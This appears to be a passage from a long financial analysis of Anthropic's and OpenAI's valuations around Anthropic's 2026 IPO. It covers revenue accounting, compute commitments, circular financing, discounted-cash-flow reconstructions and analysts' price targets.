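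The labs also count sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, which depend on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. In September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. OpenAI's sales had not changed. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

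Finshots goes too far in calling revenue counted Anthropic's way "inflated", because the partner's cut is deducted before profit. Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of $100 in sales and the lab makes a profit of $20. The lab's profit margin is 20% if it counts revenue gross, as $100, and 25% if it counts revenue net, as $80. The profit and the cash are the same either way, so the shares should be worth the same, and the fair P/S is a fifth lower under gross counting. It is a mistake to apply a multiple from a company that counts one way to a company that counts the other. At the $852 billion valuation from March, OpenAI sells for 12 times the higher revenue figure and 17 times the lower one.

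A second $70 billion figure is separate from the first. Just after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

The labs also dispute each other's revenue figures. In an internal memo, OpenAI accused Anthropic of overstating its run rate, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish its quarterly revenue, which leaves less to dispute. OpenAI's figures still mostly come from people who have seen its investor documents.

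### The calculator dispute

Before the IPO, the Financial Times published an online calculator that valued Anthropic by multiplying a reader's revenue target by a price-to-revenue multiple. In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) mocks the calculator for ignoring costs. In his example, Anthropic takes in $300 billion a year and spends $300 billion. A multiple of 5, near the bottom of the range the newspaper showed, would value the company at $1.5 trillion even though it made no profit.

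Baker is right that the calculator has no input for costs, but any multiple implies an assumption about them. With the payout ratio, growth and required return used above, a P/S of 5 implies a net margin of 41%. A reader who picks 5 is therefore assuming either that margin or a long period of further growth, without having to state either. In Baker's example the margin is zero, so the right multiple is also zero.

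The $300 billion cost figure is only an illustration, and it is high for the next few years. Baker writes that Anthropic owes several hundred billion dollars in computing fees annually, but Damodaran describes commitments of hundreds of billions in total, spread over future years. Damodaran also reports that compute costs have fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a calculator that values Anthropic from its 2028 revenue, its profit margin and the multiple investors will pay for each dollar of profit. With revenue of $195 billion and the Nasdaq-100's forward P/E of 25, a margin of 10% gives about $490 billion, 25% gives $1.2 trillion and 40% gives $1.95 trillion. A company still growing fast in 2028 would deserve a higher P/E, but these are 2028 values, and discounting them to today at 10% lowers them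 by about a sixth. Few outsiders know which margin to enter. PitchBook (2026) lists gross margin and revenue mix among five gaps in the information investors needed to judge Anthropic's earlier $965 billion price.

### Pricing and valuing

Damodaran distinguishes valuing a company, which means estimating its cash flows, growth and risk, from pricing it, which means working out what other investors will pay, usually from what they already pay for something similar. In October 2026 he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be "priced, rather than valued" at their IPOs, on "buzzy metrics" such as the annualized run rate. He likened them to the internet companies of the late 1990s, which investors priced on "eyeballs", the number of people who visited a website. According to his slides, there were 289 internet IPOs in 1999, 60% of that year's total.

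In Wang's account of the preparations for Anthropic's IPO, the companies considered as reference points were Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 53 times expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, at 41.6 times each. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* concluded that a $2 trillion valuation represented a lower multiple than similar shares commanded. But none of the three sells what Anthropic sells, and their margins and compute costs differ from Anthropic's. Even if Palantir were a perfect match, the comparison would show only that Anthropic was cheap relative to Palantir, and if Palantir is overpriced, a company that investors price by comparison with it is overpriced too.

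The history of Anthropic's multiple looks like pricing too. Rolfes calculated that investors paid 27 times its run rate in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. The multiple was about 21 in May and 22 at the IPO price. The valuation quadrupled between February and November, but the multiple fell only slightly. If investors had already expected this growth in February, the multiple should have fallen steeply as revenue grew, as the invented firm's does. Revenue may instead have kept beating expectations, which is plausible for a company that grew this fast. But after the listing, the multiple rose from 20 at the low on 25 November to 34 on 4 December, on the same quarter's revenue.

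Bankers price shares because their job is to find a number at which the shares will sell. They did poorly even at that, since the first trade was 34% above the offer price. Ashley MacNeill of the investment firm Vista Equity Partners joked about a company that sells itself on curing cancer but "can’t figure out how to price its IPO" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street still can’t price AI*).

### What buyers at high multiples have earned

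The oldest evidence concerns P/E. Sanjoy Basu (1977) sorted industrial companies on the New York Stock Exchange into five groups by P/E every year and followed their shares from 1957 to 1971. The group with the lowest ratios returned 16.3% a year on average, compared with 9.3% for the group with the highest.

Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1994) ran a similar test on US shares between 1968 and 1990, using ten groups. Over the five years after purchase, shares with the highest P/E ratios returned 11.4% a year, compared with 19.0% for those with the lowest. The expensive companies grew faster for a couple of years, then at about the same rate as the cheap ones, so investors had paid for an advantage that didn't last. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French suggest instead that this kind of result arises because cheap companies are riskier, so their owners earn more as compensation.

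Fama and French's 1992 study has a result more relevant to Anthropic, on companies that were losing money and so had no meaningful P/E. Among US shares from 1963 to 1990, these companies returned 1.46% a month, compared with 0.93% for those with the highest P/E ratios and 1.72% for those with the lowest. Many of the loss-making companies were small, and small companies did well in that period, so the result gives little reason to buy large loss-making companies, but it does mean that a missing P/E was not a warning sign in itself.

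There is less research on P/S. William Barbee, Sandip Mukherji and Gary Raines (1996) found that, between 1979 and 1991, P/S predicted a company's later stock returns more reliably than its size or book value did, and that stocks with a low P/S returned more.

The pattern has since weakened. Fama and French (2021) compared large companies that were cheap relative to book value, the accounting value of what shareholders own, with the whole market. The cheap companies beat it by 0.36 percentage points a month from 1963 to 1991, but by only 0.05 points from 1991 to 2019. Monthly returns are so noisy that Fama and French couldn't rule out that the true advantage had stayed the same. An investor who always avoided expensive shares in those later years would have missed most of the successful technology companies.

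Stocks with high price-to-sales multiples have turned out both badly and well for buyers. Sun Microsystems, which made servers, traded at about ten times revenue when its shares reached $64 in 2000. Two years later its chief executive, Scott McNealy, said that to pay buyers back within ten years at that price, Sun would have had to pay out all its revenue as dividends, with no costs or taxes. His calculation assumed no growth. Buyers were paying for growth, but Sun didn't grow, and in 2010 Oracle bought it for the equivalent of less than $2.50 for each share held in 2000. Facebook sold for about 28 times its past year's revenue at its 2012 IPO, nearly three times Sun's multiple, and its buyers did extremely well.

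A whole group of expensive companies can also earn close to the market's return. Jeremy Siegel (1998) studied the "Nifty Fifty", large growth companies that US investors favoured in the early 1970s. At the end of 1972 their average P/E was about 42, more than twice the market's. An investor who bought them all at that peak earned 12.5% a year until August 1998, compared with 12.7% for the S&P 500, but took a long time to recover from the crash of 1973–74. Owning all fifty helped, because the few that did very well made up for the many that disappointed.

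These studies report average outcomes for large groups of shares, so they are better evidence about regularly buying at high multiples than about any one company. Few of the companies in them sold for close to 65 times revenue. Research Affiliates, an investment firm that studied the labs' valuations, accepts that today's multiples may prove fair or even cheap if customers find it costly to switch models. It also warns that frontier models lose their economic value, perhaps faster than the chips they run on. In the formula, a lab that has to keep replacing its models will have a lower margin or a lower payout ratio, and either one reduces its justified price-to-sales multiple.

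## What do the AI labs earn, spend and owe today?

Of the two main AI labs, only Anthropic has published full accounts. Its first prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, covered results up to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. OpenAI's figures come from leaked accounts and from people who have seen its investor documents, so they are less reliable.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

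*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the amended figures for revenue and operating results, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the net losses for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
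|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | $14.4bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | $66.3bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | $23.3bn |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when its operating costs rose by 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic attributes its loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

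Compute is the largest cost. In the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it brought in $2.08, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Compute therefore took 48% of revenue, down from the peak of more than 250% that Damodaran found in the prospectus. In the third quarter short-term compute alone took 29% of revenue, and the operating margin before share-based pay and the charity charge fell from 19% to 15%. The margin should recover if long-term capacity replaces these expensive rentals, but one quarter is too little to show whether it will.

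### Serving models and training them

Labs use compute to answer customers' requests and to develop new models. The cost of answering requests grows with sales. A lab pays to train a model before selling access to it, and that cost doesn't depend on how many customers the model later attracts.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion, which gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The same calculation gives about 12% for the first half of 2025. 方 reports a lower gross margin of 48.61% for the twelve months to September 2026. That would put the cost of revenue at about $18 billion, which probably includes a lot of research compute.

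Kahn also puts research compute for the half-year at $9.7 billion, on top of the $2.4 billion cost of serving. That total of $12.1 billion is too high to fit the quarterly figures, because compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first, when Anthropic's entire operating costs were $6.4 billion. Perhaps the $9.7 billion already includes serving, which would leave $7.3 billion for research, or perhaps Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute leaves some compute out. Either way, Anthropic spent at least three times as much on developing models as on running them for customers.

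### Who pays Anthropic

About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Tully reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. About 250 spent more than $10 million. The five largest customers still account for 25% of revenue, which would be about $4 billion in the first half.

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so it has been offering them lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of June its customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

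### An $80 billion loss with almost no cash behind it

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million. Damodaran attributes $72 billion of the difference to noteholders' right to swap their loans for shares.

Anthropic initially owed Amazon about $3.37 for each share that Amazon's notes convert into. If a share is worth $83, Anthropic owes $83 and has to record the $79.63 increase as a loss. It never pays that amount in cash, because it will settle the debt by issuing a share. The loss is still a real cost to the other owners, because Amazon will have bought a large part of the company very cheaply. The fully diluted share count already includes Amazon's shares, so an investor who uses that count and also deducts the $72 billion counts this cost twice.

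Damodaran subtracts the $72 billion from the net loss and calls the remaining $8 billion or so an operating loss. The operating loss in the filing is less than a tenth of that, so most of the remainder must also come from outside the business of selling AI. A forecast that starts from an $8 billion half-year operating loss therefore starts with earnings that are too low.

Anthropic generated cash in the first half despite its losses. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent only $482 million on capital investment, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. The IPO and the share sale to its partners then added almost $118 billion before fees, which would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $249 billion.

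The company's free cash flow will probably worsen, even if the business does well. So far Anthropic has mostly rented finished data centres, but in some new projects it buys the chips and other equipment itself. Tully says these account for about 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic pays for the equipment upfront, while its accounts spread the cost over the equipment's life, so free cash flow can fall well below profit.

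### OpenAI's reported accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Almost $40 billion of the $60.4 billion net loss came from outside the company's operations, as did most of Anthropic's net loss.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss has also been reported as $13.5 billion. "Adjusted" usually means that a company has left out share-based pay and one-off charges. Those costs could easily explain the $2.6 billion difference, so the two figures are probably compatible, but only published accounts would confirm this. The right comparison for the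 $10.9 billion is Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, and for a figure that includes share-based pay it is Anthropic's $567 million loss.

On the adjusted measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent 85 cents. The gap is partly due to accounting, since OpenAI leaves its partners' share of some sales out of both revenue and costs, but that can't explain most of it. OpenAI has also grown more slowly recently, and its run-rate revenue stayed flat near $50 billion in October and November.

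If OpenAI used cash at the rate of its third-quarter adjusted loss, it would burn about $44 billion a year. The $122 billion it raised in March would then last a little under three years, assuming investors have paid in all of it. OpenAI could burn cash faster if it buys equipment, because it would pay before the cost appears in its operating loss, or more slowly if suppliers let it pay later. Either way, it will need new money from investors much sooner than Anthropic will.

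### Is training a running cost or an investment?

US accounting rules make companies deduct research costs, including the cost of training a model, in the year they spend the money. Optimists about the labs argue that a trained model is more like a factory, because it brings in revenue after the lab has paid for it. On that view, a lab's losses mostly reflect how fast it is investing.

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion on training in one year and $40 billion in the next, and sells each model for two years, starting in the year it is trained. Deducting training costs at once gives a second-year expense of $40 billion, while spreading each model's cost over two years gives $30 billion (half of the $20 billion plus half of the $40 billion). Spreading the cost raises that year's profit by $10 billion, though the lab has spent the same cash. If training spending then stays at $40 billion a year,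 the two methods give the same profit from the following year, so the choice mostly affects how profitable a lab looks while its spending is growing.

A lab's DCF depends heavily on how much it must keep spending to keep its customers. A lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, whereas a factory can run for decades. Anthropic's slow third quarter is some evidence of this, since Mowshowitz attributes part of it to a period when the company's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If a lab has to train a better model every year for as long as it exists, training is a running cost, however it is classified in the accounts.

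Anthropic's 85% gross margin is therefore a poor guide to its long-run profit margin, because it excludes training, its largest cost. Suppose serving customers takes 15% of revenue, and staff, sales and everything else take 20%. The operating margin is then 30% if training takes 35% of revenue, and 15% if training takes 50%. Those margins gave the invented firm values of $631 billion and $313 billion.

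Optimists make the strong counterargument that a lab trains a model once and can sell it to any number of customers, so training takes a smaller share of revenue if revenue grows faster than training budgets. That share has fallen at Anthropic over the past year. Whether it keeps falling depends on how much competitors spend, since a lab can rarely spend much less on training than they do and remain competitive.

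### Pay in shares

Companies often report "adjusted" profits that exclude share-based pay, on the grounds that it uses no cash. Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter is about $3.1 billion higher than its operating result. The charity programme accounts for $2.0 billion of the difference, which leaves about $1.1 billion, or 6% to 7% of revenue, for share-based pay.

Paying employees in stock is a real cost to the other owners. If Anthropic instead paid the same employees $1.1 billion in cash and sold $1.1 billion of new shares to cover it, its cash balance and share count would end up the same, and everyone would call the pay an expense. A forecast that starts from the adjusted margin of 15% therefore needs to lower the value per share in some other way, such as by assuming that the share count rises every year.

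Analysts usually count future share awards as an operating cost in the forecast, and include shares and options that employees already hold in the share count. Awards already granted but not yet earned should be counted in one place or the other, and at a company with billions of such shares the choice can change the value per share by several percent.

The charity charge is harder to classify. Leaving it out of a long forecast is reasonable if the programme is a one-off, but if Anthropic keeps matching gifts on this scale, the charge is a regular cost.

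### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports published within about two months of each other put Anthropic's purchase commitments anywhere from $518 billion to $901 billion. The company signed new contracts in that time, but most of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts it described. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story, used an earlier confidential draft, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) used the amendment of 10 November.

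| Version of the prospectus | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, September | at least $518bn | six partners, over ten years (KSL) |
| 26 October | $630bn | seven large contracts, 70% of them non-cancellable (Tully) |
| 26 October | up to $750bn | at least $475bn of cloud purchases, plus chip leases (Kahn) |
| 26 October | roughly $800bn | all compute commitments (Mowshowitz) |
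| 2 November | $895.4bn | all purchase commitments and leases signed by then (Rijo) |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | the same, updated (EconoTimes) |

The largest total, $895.4 billion, leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the total falls under agreements that one side can still end, or that depend on suppliers obtaining finance, sites or permits. That leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments.

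Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Payments would average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, then about $30 billion a year, though new contracts would presumably offset the drop.

### Are the commitments debt in all but name?

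Some of these commitments are very close to debt. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes even for capacity it never uses: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Other commitments are much looser. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic's unavoidable payments to SpaceX are therefore less than $4 billion at any time.

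Unlike a borrower, which has already received the money it owes, Anthropic has not yet received most of this compute and pays the cloud companies only as they deliver it. At a discount rate of 6%, and with payments spread evenly within each period, the $900.9 billion has a present value of about $630 billion, more than a quarter of Anthropic's market value. Subtracting that sum from a DCF valuation would usually count the same costs twice, because a forecast of Anthropic's profits already deducts the cost of the compute it will use.

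Anthropic's compute contracts are like debt only to the extent that they cost more than the compute turns out to be worth. They currently appear to cost less, since compute rented at short notice is more expensive than compute under long contracts. If chips improve quickly and the market price of compute falls 30% below the contract price, Anthropic will be overpaying by about $190 billion in present value. Forecasters who assume cheap compute in the 2030s should therefore check how much of it Anthropic has already bought at today's prices.

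The commitments also make the company riskier. Damodaran mentions a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade. Anthropic's customers had committed to spending about 1.2 cents for every dollar it has committed to its suppliers. Supermarkets also sign long leases without commitments from their customers, so this gap is less alarming than it sounds. But supermarket sales rarely halve, and nobody yet knows how stable spending on AI models is.

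As a rough stress test, suppose Anthropic raises no new money and its revenue stays at the third quarter's pace. It would take in $67.8 billion a year, less than the $70.7 billion due to suppliers in the first year alone. If its other costs stayed at about $5 billion a quarter, as in the second quarter, its $249 billion would run out around the end of 2030. If revenue halved, the money would run out in the summer of 2029. Both estimates are somewhat pessimistic because they ignore interest income and the chance to end or renegotiate contracts. They suggest that Anthropic is unlikely to fail in the next two years, even if growth stops. They don't support its $2.3 trillion price, since a company whose revenue never grew again would be worth a small fraction of that.

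Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. He said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, to be sure of meeting its obligations. If this is still the policy, the size of the commitments is weak evidence that management expects much faster growth than the third quarter's pace. The policy is only as good as the forecasts, though, and people often underestimate how badly things could go.

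### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer that then spends it on the supplier's products. Critics argue that this makes demand for chips and data centres look stronger than it is.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the $10 billion renting the company's data centres. Providing the compute costs the cloud company $5 billion, so it reports $10 billion of revenue and $5 billion of profit. After getting its $10 billion back, it has spent $5 billion in cash and owns a stake in the lab. If the stake is worth $10 billion, the reported profit is real. If the lab fails, the cloud company has lost the $5 billion it spent on compute, after reporting a $5 billion profit.

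Suppliers have large financial ties to Anthropic beyond the $26 billion of shares that some of them bought alongside the IPO. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google could then withhold money if Anthropic's sales fell short, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

The Broadcom notes in the title are ordinary vendor lending. Anthropic can use $42 billion of them to pay rent on chips, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. A debt growing at 9% doubles in about eight years. The rate is close to the 10% that shareholders required in the earlier examples, so Broadcom evidently doesn't regard the loan as safe.

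In September, *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute* (Ehsan, 2026) raised a related worry about a contract with Nvidia on both sides. Ehsan's point that Anthropic had not yet raised the money for the contract is no longer persuasive after the IPO.

Anthropic has spent little of the $141 billion it received from investors, which is the best evidence that suppliers have not been inflating its demand for compute with their own money. If they had, most of the $141 billion would be gone. Anthropic's operations produced cash in the first half of 2026, even after it paid for compute, so its customers' payments covered its bills from Google, Amazon and other suppliers. Some customers buy through those cloud companies, but the money still comes from businesses that use the models.

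Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, about $16 billion, went to Microsoft, which is both its largest compute supplier and one of its largest shareholders. That was more than the $13.07 billion OpenAI earned from all its customers, so investors' money, some of it from suppliers, must have paid part of Microsoft's bill. Microsoft's sales to OpenAI were real, but they could continue at that level only while OpenAI's revenue grew quickly or investors kept funding it.

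Circular financing also ties the companies' finances together. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google's stake in it would fall in value, and Google could also lose some of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes it. Defenders reply that a supplier with a stake knows the customer's business better than most investors and has good reason to help it survive a bad year. That makes a sudden failure less likely, but a supplier that extends more credit to a struggling lab would lose more if the lab later failed.

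## What have cash-flow valuations of the AI labs concluded?

On 28 October 2026, two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) gives the main inputs: revenue close to $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, $3 of extra revenue for every dollar of new capital, and a cost of capital of 9.74%. His valuation equals about $81 per fully diluted share, compared with an IPO price of $83 and a closing price of $126 on 4 December.

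The revenue forecast is bold because it requires revenue to grow about nineteenfold in ten years, or 34% a year, from the roughly $52 billion that Chittum reports Goldman Sachs expects for 2026. Damodaran compares valuing Anthropic to deciding how much to put into a college fund after reading a gifted kindergartner's report card. The result depends on how large the AI market becomes and how much of it Anthropic wins. His estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

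Damodaran also raised his margin estimate only recently. In June, he told Excess Returns that AI would probably stay a business with low gross margins, because data centre and power costs don't fall much with scale. By October, the prospectus had shown Anthropic's costs growing more slowly than its revenue. That is a good reason for the increase, but the evidence covers only a few quarters.

### Rebuilding the valuation year by year

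The table below is a simplified reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation. It uses his figures for 2036 revenue, the final margin, the capital needed for growth and the cost of capital. The other inputs are guesses that bring the total close to his, and other combinations would too. Revenue starts from $52 billion in 2026 and reaches $195 billion in 2028, in line with the forecast Anthropic reportedly gave bankers. The operating margin is zero in 2027 and rises by five points a year until it reaches 27.5%. The tax rate on operating profit is 25%. After 2036, profit grows by 4% a year, and the company earns 15% on new investment.

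| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Operating margin | Free cash flow ($bn) | Present value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 110 | 0% | −19 | −18 |
| 2028 | 195 | 5% | −21 | −17 |
| 2029 | 295 | 10% | −11 | −8 |
| 2030 | 405 | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| 2031 | 520 | 20% | 40 | 25 |
| 2032 | 635 | 25% | 81 | 46 |
| 2033 | 745 | 27.5% | 117 | 61 |
| 2034 | 845 | 27.5% | 141 | 67 |
| 2035 | 930 | 27.5% | 163 | 71 |
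| 2036 | 1,000 | 27.5% | 183 | 72 |
| After 2036 | | | | 1,082 |
| **Operations** | | | | **1,387** |
| Cash before the IPO | | | | 114 |
| **Total** | | | | **1,501** |

Cash flows after 2036 make up 78% of the value of the operations. By then Anthropic would earn about $206 billion a year after tax, more than Nvidia earns today.

If each dollar invested adds $3 of yearly revenue, adding $948 billion of yearly revenue takes $316 billion of investment over ten years. That looks low at first, because Anthropic has already committed to spending about $901 billion on compute. The two figures are compatible if Anthropic rents most of its compute and the 27.5% margin is what remains after rent.

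### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others the same. When the final margin changes, the margins in earlier years change in proportion.

| Change | Value ($tn) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | |
| 2036 revenue of $200bn (Damodaran's worst case) | 0.41 | −73% |
| 2036 revenue of $500bn | 0.82 | −45% |
| 2036 revenue of $1.5tn (Damodaran's best case) | 2.18 | +45% |
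| Final operating margin of 15% | 0.78 | −48% |
| Final operating margin of 20% | 1.07 | −29% |
| Final operating margin of 40% | 2.22 | +48% |
| Cost of capital of 10.74% | 1.24 | −18% |
| Cost of capital of 8.74% | 1.88 | +25% |
| $1.50 of revenue per dollar of capital, not $3 | 1.31 | −13% |
| Growth after 2036 of 3%, not 4% | 1.41 | −6% |
| Terminal value of 25 times free cash flow, not 15 | 2.22 | +48% |

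Revenue and margin matter most because careful people can disagree about them by a factor of two or more. They are also likely to fall short together, since a lab that loses customers to cheaper rivals would probably have to cut its prices too. With revenue of $200 billion and a margin of 15%, the valuation is $0.26 trillion, including $114 billion in cash the company already had.

The IPO and the share sale to partners added about $118 billion of cash. Including that cash, the valuation in the row for Damodaran's best-case revenue is $2.30 trillion, which equals Anthropic's market value at the 4 December price. On these inputs, a buyer at $126 earns the 9.74% cost of capital only if revenue reaches $1.5 trillion in 2036. Buyers who think Damodaran's margin is too low, or who accept a lower return, need less revenue.

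Valuations also depend on the terminal multiple, which is easy to overlook. Webull, a trading platform, quotes an estimate by Chan Ahn that $725 billion of revenue in 2036 would justify a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic, a much higher value on much less revenue than in the reconstruction. Ahn uses a discount rate of 10%, similar to Damodaran's, but assumes free cash flow of 25% of revenue, compared with 18% in the table, and a terminal value of 25 times that cash flow. At a 10% discount rate, a multiple of 25 requires cash flow to grow almost 6% a year forever, and rich economies have generally grown more slowly than that in recent decades, even with inflation included. If Anthropic is still growing fast in 2036, that is a fair argument for a longer forecast but not for permanent growth at that pace. With a 13% discount rate, Ahn's method requires $950 billion of revenue.

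### The $144 billion estimate

New Constructs, which sells stock research to investors, published *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) three weeks before the prospectus, using leaked accounts. The report argues that Anthropic has no pricing power, although growth was never its problem. It cites an index of the price customers pay for AI models' output, which fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.96 in early October.

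Dina (2026) sets out the firm's three scenarios in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*. In all of them, revenue grows about elevenfold in 2026 and doubles in 2027 to roughly $100 billion, after which the scenarios diverge. The last column below applies the reconstruction to the same revenue and margins, with the forecast ending in 2035 and the low and middle scenarios assumed to have the same margins.

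| Growth a year, 2028–2035 | After-tax margin | Revenue in 2035 | New Constructs' value | Value in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | rises to 20% over ten years | $0.4tn | $0.14tn | $0.70tn |
| 36% | the same | $1.2tn | $1.1tn | $1.60tn |
| 56% | 10% from the start | $3.6tn | $2.0tn | $2.06tn |

The $144 billion valuation and Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation assume very different revenue but nearly the same long-run margin, since an operating margin of 27.5% before tax is about 20.6% after tax at a 25% rate. The long-run margin therefore doesn't explain the tenfold gap. New Constructs' low scenario has revenue of about $435 billion in 2035, less than half the reconstruction's figure for that year. Lower revenue and a slower rise in the margin reduce the value from $1.50 trillion to about $0.70 trillion.

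That leaves more than $500 billion to explain. When New Constructs assumes profits from the start, the reconstruction comes within about 3% of its figure. When the margin improves gradually, New Constructs' figure is about $500 billion lower in both cases. The most likely reason is heavy losses in the early years. New Constructs gives Anthropic's operating margin for 2025 as −175%, and a slow climb from there would burn hundreds of billions of dollars. But the margin has already made most of that climb, with an operating loss of about 4% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Starting from that margin, the low scenario would be worth something like $700 billion, still less than a third of the market price.

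New Constructs' valuation is also more optimistic than its argument. The firm doubts that Anthropic will ever earn a profit from AI, yet its lowest scenario has Anthropic earning $89 billion after tax in 2035, about what Meta made over the past twelve months. If the argument is right, even a valuation of $144 billion is too high. The falling price index is weak support for the argument, though, because the cost of producing the same output has been falling too, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter while the index was dropping.

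The firm's best-known claim is that a $2 trillion price requires after-tax operating profit of $358 billion in 2035, about twice Nvidia's $184 billion. That figure depends on the 10% margin, because a company with such thin margins needs very large sales, $3.6 trillion here, and heavy investment to support them. With Damodaran's margin and a forecast to 2036, the reconstruction produces a $2 trillion valuation with revenue of about $1.4 trillion and profit of about $280 billion, one and a half times Nvidia's.

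### What analysts' price targets say

Most analysts who follow Anthropic publish a price target, usually the price they expect the share to reach in a year. On 7 December 方 reported that 18 analysts' targets ranged from $59 to $300 and averaged $131.09.

MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) counts at least a dozen buy ratings from these analysts, three neutral ratings and no sell ratings. But their average target is only 4% above the 4 December price, a poor return for a year's risk in a single young company. Many analysts set their targets when the shares were much cheaper. Baird's target of roughly $124 was 13% above a price of about $110, and the shares passed it within three days. Unless they raise their targets, many analysts are recommending shares that they expect to return less than the roughly 10% investors normally require.

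The lowest target comes from Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye, who on 24 November advised clients to bet against the shares. 凤凰网's *同一机构两份相反报告* (2026) reports that Wang sees investors becoming reluctant to finance data centres, and that the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, yielded about 16% in October. Wang argues that Anthropic can't serve more customers without new data centres and may have to cut prices to compete with OpenAI. He expects revenue of $120 billion in 2027, below the consensus of $136 billion.

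That revenue forecast is only 12% below the consensus, but the target is 55% below the average, so most of the difference must come from the multiple of revenue. At $59 a share, Anthropic would be worth $1.08 trillion fully diluted, or 9 times Wang's revenue forecast for 2027. The average target implies a value of about 18 times consensus revenue. Wang is therefore mainly predicting that investors will pay less for each dollar of sales, and the concern about financing gives them a reason to.

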